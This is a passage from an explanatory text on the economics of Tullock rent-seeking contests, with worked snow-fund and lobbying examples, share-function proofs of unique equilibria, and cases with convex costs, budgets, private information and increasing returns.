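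Suppose three workers who value a reward at 90, 45 and 22.5 choose in turn between two contests, A and B. The first worker enters A. The second would earn $45 \times (1/3)^2 = 5$ there but would be alone in B, so the second enters B. The third would earn 0.9 against the first worker in A and 2.5 against the second in B, so the third also enters B. The second worker's payoff drops to 20, which is still more than the 5 available in A.

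Thach and colleagues prove that in this simple case the method always produces an outcome in which no one would rather have picked another contest. The proof depends on taking the workers in the right order. When workers also differ in efficiency and in how their costs rise, no obvious order exists, so Thach and colleagues use a language model to search for a scoring rule that produces a good one.

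### When one participant's cost changes

The table compares the original contest with three variations. The prize is 90 throughout, and Firms 1, 2 and 3 appear in that order.

| Costs | Cut-off cost | Contributions | Total | Spending | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 20, 10, 0 | 30 | 40 | 40, 10, 0 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2.5 | 21.6, 7.2, 7.2 | 36 | 50.4 | 32.4, 3.6, 3.6 |
| 0.5, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 28.8, 7.2, 0 | 36 | 28.8 | 57.6, 3.6, 0 |
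| 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 22.5, 0, 22.5 | 45 | 45 | 22.5, 0, 22.5 |

Lowering an active participant's cost lowers the cut-off $k^*$, which raises the total and cuts everyone else's share and payoff. Firm 2's rivals affect it only through this cut-off, which is the same in the second row, where a new competitor has entered, as in the third, where Firm 1 has halved its cost. Firm 2 therefore clears 7.2 tonnes and earns 3.6 in both cases.

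Both changes raise the total cleared from 30 to 36 tonnes at the same cost to the city. Firm 3's entry raises the firms' spending from 40 to 50.4, while Firm 1's cheaper equipment cuts it to 28.8. With the cheaper equipment (third row), Firm 1 has 80 per cent of the total, so the shares are more concentrated and the firms keep more of the fund as profit.

More generally, differentiating the spending formula shows that a small cut in one active participant's cost lowers total spending if that participant's share is above $(1-H)/(m-1)$, where $H$ is the Herfindahl index, and raises it if the share is below that. The threshold is never higher than $1/m$, so cutting the cost of a participant with an above-average share always reduces total spending.

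In the fourth row, Firm 3's cost has fallen to 1, and Firm 2 has dropped out because its cost of 2 now equals the cut-off. Spending is 45, less than the 50.4 when Firm 3's cost was 2. Making a weak participant stronger raises spending at first, but can lower it when that participant drives another out.

Leaders and laggards also respond differently in equilibrium. Since $y_j = Y - k_jY^2/R$, when another contestant's lower cost raises the total slightly, $j$'s contribution changes by $2\sigma_j - 1$ per unit of that rise, so it increases only if $j$'s share is above a half. When Firm 3 entered, Firm 1 went from 20 tonnes to 21.6 and Firm 2 went from 10 to 7.2.

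Matros (2006), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, proves the corresponding result for an extra player, who raises dissipation, lowers every existing player's chance of winning, and may raise or lower individual spending. When players are identical, an extra competitor never makes anyone spend more.

Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues summarise Stein's findings that when a player's valuation of the prize rises, that player spends more, wins more often and earns a higher payoff, and total outlay rises. They also report that both players' efforts rise with the higher valuation, but under the formulas the weaker player's effort falls. If two lobbyists value a prize at 90 and 45, they spend 20 and 10. If the first valuation doubles to 180, they spend 28.8 and 7.2. Both efforts rise if the lower valuation increases instead.

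The lobbyists' total outlay rises from 30 to 36 in this example, whereas the snow firms' spending fell when Firm 1's cost halved, even though effective costs and contributions are the same in both cases. The lobbyists contribute money, so they spend exactly what they contribute. Firm 1 clears more snow but pays half as much for each tonne. As a share of the prize's value to the keener lobbyist, though, total outlay falls from a third to a fifth.

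### Few lobbyists and small outlays

Hillman and Riley used unequal valuations to explain why few contenders take an active part in contests for political influence, and why those who do spend little compared with the value of the prize.

For example, suppose a tariff is worth 90 to one firm, 45 to a second and 22.5 to each of twelve others, so that their effective costs are 1, 2 and 4, as in the snow fund. The first firm spends 20 and the second spends 10. Their total of 30 is more than the tariff is worth to any of the other twelve, so those firms don't lobby. The total is also only a third of what the tariff is worth to the first firm. If the tariff were worth 90 to all fourteen firms, they would all lobby and spend about 84 in total.

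The gap can be much wider. Suppose the tariff is worth 90 to one firm and 5 to everyone else. The others would all drop out if total outlay reached 5, so the total stays below 5 however many of them there are. That is less than 6 per cent of the tariff's value to the first firm, which would fit Tullock's impression that rent seekers spend about a tenth of what is at stake. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, confirm that with two types of contestant, spending can be an arbitrarily small proportion of the prize even when there are many contestants.

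A similar result holds if the biggest spender always wins. In Hillman and Long's example, Helen values the prize more than Dan does. She never bids more than his valuation, because that is enough to beat him, and he often bids nothing. If their valuations are 90 and 45, Helen spends 22.5 on average and Dan spends 11.25. If both valued the prize at 90, they would together spend 90 on average. When there are more than two contenders, only the two with the highest valuations compete, so these contests have even fewer active contenders than Tullock's.

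Waste can be high even when outlays are low, because the contestant who values the prize less may win. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues add this loss to the outlay. With valuations of 90 and 45, the lobbyists in a Tullock contest spend 30 in total. The second lobbyist wins a third of the time, losing 45 in value each time, or 15 on average. The average total loss is therefore 45, the same as if both had valued the prize at 90. The second lobbyist could sell the prize to the first after winning it, but Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues point out that the prospect of resale can make both spend more in the contest.

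Cornes and Hartley object that the explanation depends on having few contestants of the strongest type. In the example with valuations of 90 and 5, if a second firm values the tariff at 90, the two strong firms spend 45 between them, nine times as much as before, and the firms that value it at 5 stop lobbying. A third strong firm raises the total to 60.

In terms of costs, if $n_1$ participants share the lowest cost $k_1$ and they alone are active, the cut-off is $n_1k_1/(n_1-1)$. Everyone with the next lowest cost, $k_2$, stays out if this is no higher than $k_2$, which happens when

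$$n_1 \ \ge\ \frac{k_2}{k_2 - k_1} .$$

If the lowest-cost participants have a cost of 1 and their rivals have a cost of 1.25, five low-cost participants are enough to keep out any number of rivals, because their cut-off is exactly $5/4$. With only four, the cut-off before anyone else joins is $4/3$, so the rivals take part. The number required grows as the costs get closer, and reaches 101 when the rivals have a cost of 1.01. Economists apply the same reasoning to Bitcoin miners with different electricity prices.

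Once the players with the lowest cost have driven out the rest, the contest is between equals. Five such players together spend 80 per cent of the prize, and a hundred spend 99 per cent. Inequality therefore reduces spending only while few players have the lowest cost. Cornes and Hartley don't say how common that is in politics. Hillman and Riley's account suits a policy that matters a great deal to one company and slightly to many others, but it does much less to explain why ten similar companies would spend little on a subsidy that any of them could win.

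The argument that the strongest participants drive out the rest also assumes that a participant's first unit has only a limited effect on its share. If the contest instead raises contributions to a power $r$ below one before computing shares, the first unit is so productive that even the participant with the highest costs contributes something. With many equal participants, total spending then approaches the fraction $r$ of the prize instead of the whole prize. Cornes and Hartley think it implausible that a tiny effort could be so productive, and suggest replacing $x^r$ with $(x+b)^r - b^r$, where $b$ is a small positive constant. Returns still diminish, but participants with costs above a cut-off again contribute nothing, and spending in large contests again approaches the full value of the prize.

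## Proofs that there is exactly one equilibrium, 1997 to 2025

The procedure for finding the active participants sorts them by cost, so it assumes that every unit a participant supplies costs it the same. This is often false, for example when a snow firm has to pay overtime after its crew has worked a full shift, so its tenth tonne costs more than its first. In such cases the model makes a definite prediction only if there is exactly one equilibrium.

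The standard theorems, Nash's among them, can't settle this, because payoffs jump where nobody contributes and best responses first rise and then fall.

### Getting round the jump at zero

*Equilibrium Existence in Tullock Contests with Incomplete Information* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to prove that an equilibrium exists despite the jump in payoffs when the total is zero. One starts by forbidding zero contributions. If the city requires every firm to clear at least a kilogram, the total cannot be zero, so payoffs are continuous and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The proof then follows the equilibria as the minimum falls to a gram, then a milligram, and so on toward zero.

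The total cleared in these equilibria stays away from zero, where payoffs jump, however small the minimum. At least one firm clears no more than half the total. An extra tonne earns that firm the going rate, $90/Y$, times its rivals' share of the total, which gives at least $45/Y$. In equilibrium this gain cannot exceed the firm's cost per tonne, which is at most 4, so the total is at least 11.25 tonnes. The equilibria therefore approach a point where payoffs are continuous, and that point is an equilibrium of the original contest.

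The other way uses a theorem that Philip Reny published in 1999. The theorem allows payoffs to jump as long as, whenever the players are not in equilibrium, one of them has a choice that guarantees it more than it is getting, even if the others change their choices slightly. This condition holds when nobody clears any snow. At least one firm is then getting less than the whole fund, and it can secure nearly all of it by clearing a small amount, even if its rivals each clear a much smaller amount.

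Both arguments show that an equilibrium exists, but neither shows that it is the only one.

### Lottery tickets and Cournot markets

Szidarovszky and Okuguchi (1997), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Pure Nash Equilibrium in Rent-Seeking Games*, proved that every contest in a wide class has exactly one pure equilibrium, in which nobody expects to lose money. In their model, a function $f_i$ converts participant $i$'s spending into lottery tickets, and the participant's chance of winning is their share of all the tickets. They assume that each $f_i$ is twice differentiable, strictly increasing and concave, so an extra unit of money never buys more tickets than the unit before it.

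It helps to let participants choose their number of tickets, $y_i$, directly. If $g_i(y_i)$ is what $y_i$ tickets cost participant $i$, the payoff becomes

$$\pi_i = R\,\frac{y_i}{Y} - g_i(y_i).$$

Because $f_i$ is concave, $g_i$ is convex, which means each ticket costs at least as much as the one before. Proportional sharing with weights is the special case $g_i(y) = k_iy$.

This payoff also describes a market in Cournot's 1838 model of competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output. If the price is $R/Y$, customers spend $R$ in total, and each firm earns revenue in proportion to its output. The snow fund is such a market, with the city as the only customer. The Tullock case still needed its own proof because revenue in ordinary Cournot markets falls smoothly to zero as output does, whereas the city would pay the full 90 even if total output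 were a single gram.

### The share-function proof

Cornes and Hartley credit Szidarovszky and Okuguchi with the first proof of the theorem, and offer a shorter one that uses the share function, a participant's best-response share at each total $Y$. With linear costs, this is the $\sigma$ that solves $R(1-\sigma)/Y = k_i$, or zero if that would be negative:

$$s_i(Y) = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{k_iY}{R}\right\}.$$

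Each participant's share function starts close to one when the total is tiny, falls in a straight line, and reaches zero at $R/k_i$. For the three snow firms, with costs of 1, 2 and 4, the shares add up as follows:

| Total in tonnes | Firms with a positive share | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Below 22.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | $3 - 7Y/90$ |
| 22.5 to 45 | 1 and 2 | $2 - 3Y/90$ |
| 45 to 90 | 1 | $1 - Y/90$ |
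| 90 and above | None | 0 |

The sum starts near 3, falls to 1.25 at 22.5 tonnes and 0.5 at 45 tonnes, and does not jump where firms drop out. It equals one only at 30 tonnes.

The same holds for any two or more participants. The sum of their shares starts near $n$, falls continuously wherever it is positive, and ends at zero, so it equals one at exactly one total $Y^*$. If each participant contributes $s_i(Y^*)\,Y^*$, the contributions add up to $Y^*$ because the shares add up to one. Each contribution is a best response by the definition of the share function, so together they form an equilibrium.

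There can't be another equilibrium. In any equilibrium somebody contributes, so the total is positive. Each participant's share must equal the value of its share function at that total, and the shares must add up to one, which happens only when the total is $Y^*$.

The proof uses each firm's share of the total, so it works even though the best response is hump-shaped. Firm 2 clears 10 tonnes whether its rivals clear 5 or 20, but its share falls from two-thirds of 15 tonnes to one-third of 30.

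The proof covers only equilibria in which every participant chooses a definite contribution. Ewerhart and Quartieri (2019), in *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information*, rule out equilibria in which participants randomise. If a rival randomises, a participant averages its payoff over the rival's possible contributions. Each further unit the participant contributes brings in less than the one before, whatever the rival contributes, so the same is true on average. The participant therefore has a single best contribution and no reason to randomise.

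### Costs that rise with each unit

With convex costs, the marginal cost $g_i'(y)$ replaces $k_i$ in the first-order condition:

$$(1-\sigma)R = g_i'(\sigma Y)\,Y .$$

This equation usually has no closed-form solution for $\sigma$, but the proof needs only the shape of the share function. As $\sigma$ rises from zero to one with $Y$ fixed, the left side falls from $R$ to zero, while the right side never falls because marginal cost never does. The two sides can therefore be equal at only one share.

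Now raise $Y$. The right side becomes larger at every $\sigma$, so the two sides meet at a smaller share. When $Y$ is close to zero the right side is negligible, which puts the share close to one, and when $Y$ is very large the share is close to or at zero. These are the same properties as before, so the sum of the shares again equals one exactly once. (The argument breaks down if tickets get cheaper as a participant buys more, because one total can then go with two different shares.)

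The condition also determines who stays out. At $\sigma = 0$ the two sides are $R$ and $g_i'(0)\,Y$. If the second is at least as large as the first, no positive share can satisfy the condition, so participant $i$ contributes nothing when

$$\frac{R}{Y} \le g_i'(0).$$

The left side of the inequality is the going rate, and the right side is the cost of the first unit. If the first unit costs nothing, the inequality never holds, so the participant never drops out, however inefficient it is. The cost of later units affects how much an active participant contributes, but not whether it takes part at a given rate.

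Suppose Firm 3's first tonne costs 2 and each further tonne costs 1 more than the last, while Firms 1 and 2 still pay 1 and 2 for every tonne. Clearing ten tonnes would cost Firm 3 about 7 a tonne on average. Firm 3 takes part anyway and clears about 0.8 tonnes, whereas a firm with a constant cost of 3 a tonne would stay out.

Quadratic costs are the standard example of a free first unit. Let the cost be $k_iy^2/2$, so that the marginal cost is $k_iy$. The condition becomes $(1-\sigma)R = k_i\sigma Y^2$, and this one does have a neat solution:

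$$s_i(Y) = \frac{R}{R + k_iY^2}.$$

When $k$ is 1, 2 and 4 and the fund is 90, the shares add up to one at a total of about 9.74 tonnes. The table compares this outcome with the one under constant costs of 1, 2 and 4 per tonne.

| Firm | Share, constant costs | Share, quadratic costs | Tonnes, quadratic costs | Payoff, constant costs | Payoff, quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 49% | 4.7 | 40 | 32.6 |
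| 2 | 33% | 32% | 3.1 | 10 | 19.1 |
| 3 | 0% | 19% | 1.9 | 0 | 10.3 |

Under quadratic costs the ratio $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$ is inversely proportional to $k$, so doubling a firm's cost halves the ratio but never brings it to zero. Firm 3, which the other two previously shut out, now has nearly a fifth of the fund. Firm 1 loses share because its advantage shrinks as its tonnage grows. Its fifth tonne costs 4.5, more than Firm 3's first.

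The firms spend 28 in total, or 31 per cent of the fund, compared with 44 per cent under constant costs. In a contest between $n$ identical participants, total spending is $(n-1)/n$ of the prize with constant costs and half of that with quadratic costs. With a quadratic cost, the number of tickets grows with the square root of spending, so the contest is a Tullock contest with an exponent of one-half. Cornes and Hartley prove that total spending with an exponent $r$ below one is at most $r(n-1)/n$ of the prize, and reaches that level only if all participants are identical.

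As the number of participants grows, each contributes so little that its cost per unit is almost constant, unless the first unit is free. In applied work, therefore, both who stays out and how much a large group spends depend on the cost of a participant's first unit, which is hard to observe, particularly for those who never contribute.

*Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (Reichel, 2025) models a triathlon in which swimming in others' wake lowers an athlete's cost of effort in the cycling and running that follow. Costs are quadratic, so every athlete who continues makes some effort and gains from the contest itself. To explain why anyone withdraws after the swim, Reichel gives athletes an outside payoff if they withdraw, which includes the value of an extra training session.

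Among convex cost functions, constant unit costs give a participant with a given share the lowest payoff. When costs are convex, no unit costs more than the last one, so the participant's total cost is at most $y_i\,g_i'(y_i)$, which equals $R\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$ by the first-order condition. The payoff is therefore at least $R\sigma_i^2$. Since $\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$ is at most $1/4$, a participant's total cost still never exceeds a quarter of the prize.

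### Budgets

Yamazaki's *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium* (2008) shows that the equilibrium is still unique when participants have limited budgets and differ in the size of those budgets, the effectiveness of their spending and the value they place on the prize. Yamazaki's later *On the Unique Existence of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium in Smooth Asymmetric Contests* gives a simpler proof, using share functions, for participants whose tickets vary smoothly with spending.

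If a budget limits a participant to $b$ units, its share at a total of $Y$ is the smaller of its ordinary share and $b/Y$. Both fall as $Y$ rises, so the smaller does too, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Suppose Firm 1 has only 10 to spend, so it can clear at most 10 tonnes instead of the 20 it would choose. With constant costs of 1, 2 and 4, the new equilibrium is as follows:

- Firm 1 clears its 10 tonnes and has 46 per cent of the total. Its payoff falls from 40 to about 31.
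- Firm 2 clears about 11.2 tonnes and has 51 per cent. Its payoff rises from 10 to about 24.
- Firm 3 clears about 0.6 tonnes and has 3 per cent, although it stayed out before.

The total falls from 30 tonnes to about 21.9, which raises the rate to just over 4 a tonne and makes it worthwhile for Firm 3 to enter. Capping the strongest participant can therefore lead a weak one to enter whose own circumstances haven't changed.

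Yamazaki notes that budgets make no difference if they all exceed the value of the prize. The bound on a participant's spending gives a sharper result, that a budget of at least a quarter of the prize's value never binds.

Yamazaki's 2008 proof also allows abrupt changes in marginal cost, such as an overtime rate. If Firm 2 pays 2 a tonne for its first 8 tonnes and 3 after that, it clears exactly 8 tonnes over a range of totals $Y$, because the eighth tonne is worth clearing at 2 but a ninth isn't worth clearing at 3. Over that range its share is $8/Y$, which falls as $Y$ rises, just as it does for a firm that has hit its budget.

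### A prize that shrinks as contributions grow

Uniqueness in the contest also follows from a general theorem about Cournot markets. In 2014 Christian Ewerhart proved that the equilibrium is unique in a broad class of these markets, but his theorem excludes those in which revenue jumps at zero. *On Cournot Oligopolies with a Biconcave Price Function* (von Mouche, 2025) proves a variant that includes them. This variant covers Szidarovszky and Okuguchi's contests as the case in which the price is one divided by total output and costs are convex.

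For Tullock's own contest, this confirms what was already known, but it also shows what happens when the prize depends on the total. Suppose the price is $R/Y^a$ with $a$ greater than one, so that the prize the participants divide, $R/Y^{a-1}$, shrinks as they contribute more. Von Mouche shows that, with increasing, convex costs, there is exactly one equilibrium if the number of participants exceeds $a$, and otherwise none.

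Share functions explain why. If $p$ is the price and costs are constant, the first-order condition is $p(1 - a\sigma) = k_i$, which gives a share of

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{a}\left(1 - \frac{k_i}{p}\right).$$

As the total approaches zero, the price grows without limit and each participant's share approaches $1/a$ instead of one. The sum of $n$ participants' shares therefore starts near $n/a$, and it can equal one only if $n$ is larger than $a$.

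When $a = 2$, doubling the tonnage halves the fund. Two firms would each have a share of less than a half at every total, so their shares never add up to one. Whatever the two clear, at least one would gain by clearing less, because the fund grows as the total shrinks. A third firm adds enough competition to keep the total from shrinking this way, and there is then a single equilibrium. Von Mouche's theorem does not allow limits on each firm's output, so it does not cover contests with budgets.

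### Equilibria without formulas

Knowing that there is one equilibrium is different from being able to write it down. In the quadratic example, setting the sum of the shares to one and writing $z$ for $Y^2/R$ gives

$$8z^3 = 7z + 2 .$$

This cubic equation has a solution in terms of roots, though a messy one. With five firms and quadratic costs, the equation has degree five, and equations of that degree generally have no such solution.

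Ewerhart (2024), in *Solving the n-player Tullock contest*, proves that, in general, no formula built from arithmetic and roots gives the equilibrium efforts, winning probabilities or payoffs in terms of the participants' characteristics. The proof uses Galois theory, the branch of algebra that determines which equations have solutions in roots. The known exceptions are contests with equal valuations, constant returns or only two players. The formula for the cut-off cost is an example of the constant-returns case. In the two-player case, if only Firms 1 and 2 competed under quadratic costs, their shares would be in the ratio $\sqrt{2}$ to 1, or about 59 and 41 per cent.

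The equilibrium isn't hard to compute, even though Ewerhart calls the contest intractable in this sense. The sum of the shares always falls as the total rises, so trial and error will find the total at which the shares add up to 1. With quadratic costs, a guess of 9 tonnes gives a sum of 1.10 and a guess of 10 gives 0.97, so the total lies between them. A guess of 9.5 gives 1.03, which narrows the range to between 9.5 and 10. Twenty such halvings locate the total to within a millionth of a tonne. But without a formula, economists can't read off how one firm's cost affects another's share. They have to work with the properties of the share functions or compute examples.

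### When costs or valuations are private

All these proofs assume that each firm knows the other firms' costs. If it doesn't, it faces a range of possible totals, and the search over a single number $Y$ no longer works.

Ewerhart and Quartieri model this with a finite list of possible states of the world. Each participant receives a private signal, called its type, and chooses a contribution for each possible type. The private information can concern valuations, costs, budgets or how spending translates into tickets. They prove that an equilibrium exists by setting a minimum bid and letting it shrink to zero, as in the snow fund with its minimum of a kilogram.

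Ewerhart and Quartieri prove uniqueness by contradiction, starting from the assumption that there are two different equilibria. At each point on the straight line between them, they multiply each type's marginal payoff by the change in that type's contribution from the first equilibrium to the second, then add up the results. This sum can't be positive at the first equilibrium, since no type gains by changing its contribution, and it can't be negative at the second for the same reason. But they show that the sum falls all the way along the line, so it would have to be negative at the second equilibrium.

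The argument requires each participant's valuation to be the product of a common factor, which may depend on the state, and a private factor, which depends only on that participant's type. This covers lobbyists who know their own valuations but not their rivals', and rivals who would value the prize equally but have different information about it. It excludes many cases in which one participant's valuation depends partly on another's signal.

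A contest with private budgets may have no equilibrium. Suppose lobbyists A and B each value a licence at 90 or at 20, independently and with equal chances, and each knows only its own valuation. If B values the licence at 20, it has no money to spend. When A's valuation is 20, A knows that B has no money half of the time, in which case any positive sum wins the licence. If the high-valuation type of B spends 10 or more, A has no best response, because it wants to spend as little as possible above zero and there is no smallest positive amount. If that type of B spends less than 10, A has a best response, but the first-order conditions then require that type to spend about 10.4. So there is no equilibrium. Ewerhart and Quartieri show that this happens whenever the high valuation is at least four times the low one.

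An equilibrium exists again if A receives the licence by default when neither lobbyist spends anything. A then spends nothing when its valuation is 20, and each lobbyist spends 11.25 when its valuation is 90. So in this example, whether an equilibrium exists depends on how the prize is divided when nobody spends anything.

Uncertainty about the rivals' total $S$ also changes who stays out. The first unit earns the rate $R/S$, so a participant that doesn't know $S$ stays out if the average of this rate over the possible totals is no higher than the cost of its first unit. Firm 3, with a cost of 4, stays out when its rivals are certain to clear 30 tonnes, because the rate is then 3. If they are equally likely to clear 10 tonnes or 50, the average total is still 30, but the average rate is $(9 + 1.8)/2 = 5.4$, so Firm 3 takes part.

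Gallice (2014), in *Rent-seeking contests with private valuations*, proposes a simpler threshold for contestants who know only their own valuation and the average valuation $\bar v$. Each one assumes that every rival has the average valuation and reasons in the same way. With a unit cost of 1, contestant $i$ then spends money only if

$$v_i > \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^2 \bar v .$$

In Gallice's example, four contestants have valuations of 36, 25, 16 and 9, and all know that the average in the population is 16. The threshold is 9, so they spend 9, 6, 3 and 0. If they knew one another's valuations, they would spend about 8.8, 5.9, 0.6 and 0. The first two spend almost the same amount either way, but the third spends five times as much when it doesn't know that it faces two strong rivals.

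The rule requires little of the contestants, but it isn't a full equilibrium with private information, since they ignore the spread of their rivals' valuations. With two contestants, each stays out if its valuation is at most a quarter of the average. If both valuations are that low, neither contestant spends anything and a coin toss decides who gets the prize, although either could have won it for certain by spending any positive amount.

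## Increasing returns and fixed costs: when an equilibrium is missing or not unique

The uniqueness proofs all require each additional lottery ticket to cost a participant at least as much as the one before. Many real contests don't meet this condition. A firm clearing snow from a whole district can send out full trucks, Bitcoin miners get cheaper electricity when they buy in bulk, and a small lobbying campaign may achieve nothing.

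Tullock's exponent covers such cases. Participant $i$ spends $x_i$ and receives the share

$$\sigma_i = \frac{a_i x_i^r}{a_1x_1^r + \dots + a_nx_n^r},$$

with $r$ above one. Here $x_i$ is money, and $a_i$ measures how far that money goes. A firm that pays $c_i$ a tonne has $a_i = c_i^{-r}$. The term $a_ix_i^r$ is the participant's number of tickets, and $Y$ is everyone's tickets added up. With $r = 2$, doubling one's spending buys four times the tickets.

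### Why the first-order condition can pick a loss

If a participant raises its spending by 1 per cent, its tickets rise by $r$ per cent and its share by about $r(1-\sigma)$ per cent. The gain in prize money matches the extra cost when

$$x = r\,R\,\sigma(1-\sigma).$$

This is the first-order condition, and putting it into the payoff gives

$$\pi = R\,\sigma\,\bigl[1 - r(1-\sigma)\bigr].$$

When $r$ is at most one, the bracket is positive for any positive share. When $r$ is above one, it is negative if the share is below $1 - 1/r$, so a participant who satisfies the first-order condition with such a share makes a loss and would do better to stay out. In equilibrium, every active participant therefore has a share of at least $1 - 1/r$, which is a third when $r = 1.5$ and a half when $r = 2$.

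When $r > 1$, $x^r$ is much smaller than $x$ near zero, so the first bit of spending buys almost no tickets. The payoff falls at first, may then rise to a peak, and finally falls for good. Cornes and Hartley show that the payoff curve has at most two flat points, a trough and then a peak, so we only need to check whether the payoff at the peak is above zero. In their example, $a = 1$, $r = 3/2$ and $R = 2$. The table gives the payoff from different amounts of spending against three levels of rivals' tickets.

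| Spending | Rivals hold 0.65 | Rivals hold 1.09 | Rivals hold 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.007 | −0.044 | −0.052 |
| 0.25 | 0.073 | −0.044 | −0.074 |
| 0.50 | 0.205 | −0.010 | −0.072 |
| 0.67 | 0.245 | 0 | −0.076 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | −0.003 | −0.083 |
| 1.00 | 0.212 | −0.042 | −0.130 |

Against 0.65 tickets, the participant's best response is to spend 0.75. Against 1.09 tickets (exactly $\sqrt{32/27}$), the payoff at the curve's peak is zero, so spending two-thirds and spending nothing are equally good. Against 1.30 tickets, the curve still has a peak at a spending of about 0.53, but the participant would lose 0.07 there, so its best response is to stay out.

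With $r = 1$, the best response falls continuously to zero as rivals contribute more, but here it jumps from two-thirds to zero.

### Equal participants

If $n$ equal participants are all active, each has a share of $1/n$, and that must be at least $1 - 1/r$. Rearranging gives

$$r \le \frac{n}{n-1}.$$

Two equal participants can both be active up to an exponent of 2, three up to 1.5, and ten up to about 1.11. Above the limit, their total spending under the first-order condition would exceed the prize. With an exponent of 1.8, three equal snow firms would spend 36 each, or 108 in total, to win a fund of 90.

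When there isn't room for everybody, some can stay out. In 1992 Pérez-Castrillo and Verdier found equilibria of identical contestants in which only some are active, and Cornes and Hartley extended their results. Suppose $m$ participants are active. Each spends $rR(m-1)/m^2$, and the group is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- Nobody in the group loses money, so $m \le r/(r-1)$.
- The group's tickets are numerous enough that an outsider couldn't profit by joining.

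With an exponent of 1.8, any two of the three snow firms can be active. Each spends 40.5 and keeps 4.5. The third firm would lose money by spending any positive amount, so it stays out. There are therefore three equilibria, one for each pair, and nothing in the model favours one over the others.

The number of active participants may also be undetermined. With three equal participants, the example from the table has an equilibrium in which all three are active, and each spends 2/3, faces 1.09 tickets and breaks even. It also has equilibria in which only two are active. Each of them spends 0.75 and has an expected profit of 0.25, while the third faces 1.30 tickets and stays out. With ten equal participants, there would be 120 equilibria with three active and 45 with two.

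Similarly, with five equal snow firms and an exponent of 9/7, equilibria exist with three firms active and with four. Three active firms spend 77 of the fund in total and keep about 4.3 each. Four spend 87 and keep 0.8 each. Five can't all be active because 9/7 is above 5/4, the limit for five active firms. If only two were active, a third would gain by entering.

Cornes and Hartley prove that equal participants have at least one such equilibrium if and only if $r$ is at most 2. Above 2, each active participant would need more than half the prize, which is impossible because every equilibrium has at least two active participants.

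Total spending by $m$ equal active participants is $r(m-1)/m$ of the prize. A higher exponent $r$ makes each participant spend more, but it can also reduce the number who can be active. With a large pool of equal participants, three can be active at an exponent of 1.5, and together they spend the full value of the prize. At 1.6 only two can be active, and together they spend 80 per cent of it.

### Two participants with unequal costs

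Suppose participant A pays $c_A$ per unit, participant B pays $c_B$, and A is the cheaper. If both are active, each spends $rR\sigma_A\sigma_B$, so they spend the same amount. Their tickets are then in the ratio $(c_B/c_A)^r$, which gives A the share

$$\sigma_A = \frac{1}{1 + (c_A/c_B)^r}.$$

B's share has to be at least $1 - 1/r$, so A's can be at most $1/r$. Therefore a pure equilibrium exists only if

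$$r \le 1 + \left(\frac{c_A}{c_B}\right)^r .$$

The condition is also sufficient. A's share is larger than B's, so if B breaks even A makes a profit, and each is at the peak of its payoff curve. Since $r$ appears on both sides, the limit has to be worked out numerically:

| B's cost as a multiple of A's | Largest exponent with a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1.19 |
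| 10 | 1.08 |

Firms 1 and 2 from the snow fund have costs of 1 and 2. At an exponent of 1.3, each spends about 24, and Firm 2 collects 26. At 1.5, each would spend about 26, but Firm 2 would collect only 23.5, so it would rather stay out. Firm 1 competing alone can't be an equilibrium either, so no pure equilibrium exists, although two firms with equal costs would have one at the same exponent.

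Cornes and Hartley show that for any exponent $r > 1$ there are two efficiencies for which no equilibrium exists. The boundary in their construction is the condition above.

Linking several contests can cause the same failure at $r = 1$ or even lower. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two players who compete in $n$ separate contests for one prize, which depends on how many each wins. Suppose the city holds a plain lottery in each of two districts and gives the 90 to Firm 2 only if it wins both. Firm 2 wins each with a chance of one-third, so it wins both one time in nine, which is worth 10 on average. But the first-order conditions require it to spend 13.3 in total. It would do better to stay out, so again there is no pure equilibrium. Fan and colleagues prove that if the prize rule may favour a named player, a pure equilibrium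 is guaranteed for all costs only when $r \le 1/n$. If the rule must treat both players alike, the limit is $1/\lceil n/2 \rceil$, where $n/2$ is rounded up to a whole number.

### One total, two consistent choices

The share function, which gives a participant's best-response share at each total, is useful again when there are more than two unequal participants. With $r$ above one, a participant can have two different best-response shares at the same total. Cornes and Hartley therefore replace the function with a share correspondence, which lists every share consistent with the total.

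Two thresholds describe it. Consider a participant who is indifferent between entering and staying out. It has the minimum share, $(r-1)/r$, and breaks even, so it spends $R(r-1)/r$. From this one can work out its own tickets, its rivals' tickets and the total:

$$\underline{Y}_i = a_iR^r\,\frac{(r-1)^{r-1}}{r^r}, \qquad \overline{Y}_i = r\,\underline{Y}_i .$$

The lower threshold $\underline{Y}_i$ is the number of rivals' tickets at which entry stops being profitable. The upper threshold $\overline{Y}_i$ is the total number of tickets at that point, including the participant's own. In the example with $R = 2$, the thresholds are 1.09 and 1.63.

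If the total is below the lower threshold, the participant must be active, since its rivals hold too few tickets to keep it out. If the total is above the upper threshold, it must stay out. Between the thresholds, either choice is consistent with the total, so the total alone doesn't determine whether the participant is active. For example, if the total is 1.30, a participant who holds no tickets faces 1.30 and is right to stay out, while one who holds half of them faces only 0.65 and is right to be active.

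A group of participants can be the active group in an equilibrium if and only if its members' shares add up to one at some total that is no higher than any member's upper threshold and no lower than any outsider's lower threshold. Cornes and Hartley prove that each such group has exactly one equilibrium, so multiple equilibria always differ in who takes part.

The number of active participants can't exceed $r/(r-1)$, whatever their costs, because each needs at least a share $(r-1)/r$ of the prize. If exponents differ, the minimum shares of the active participants, $1 - 1/r_i$, can't add up to more than one. Two participants with exponents of 1.5 and 4 can't both be active, because their minimum shares, $1/3$ and $3/4$, add up to more than one.

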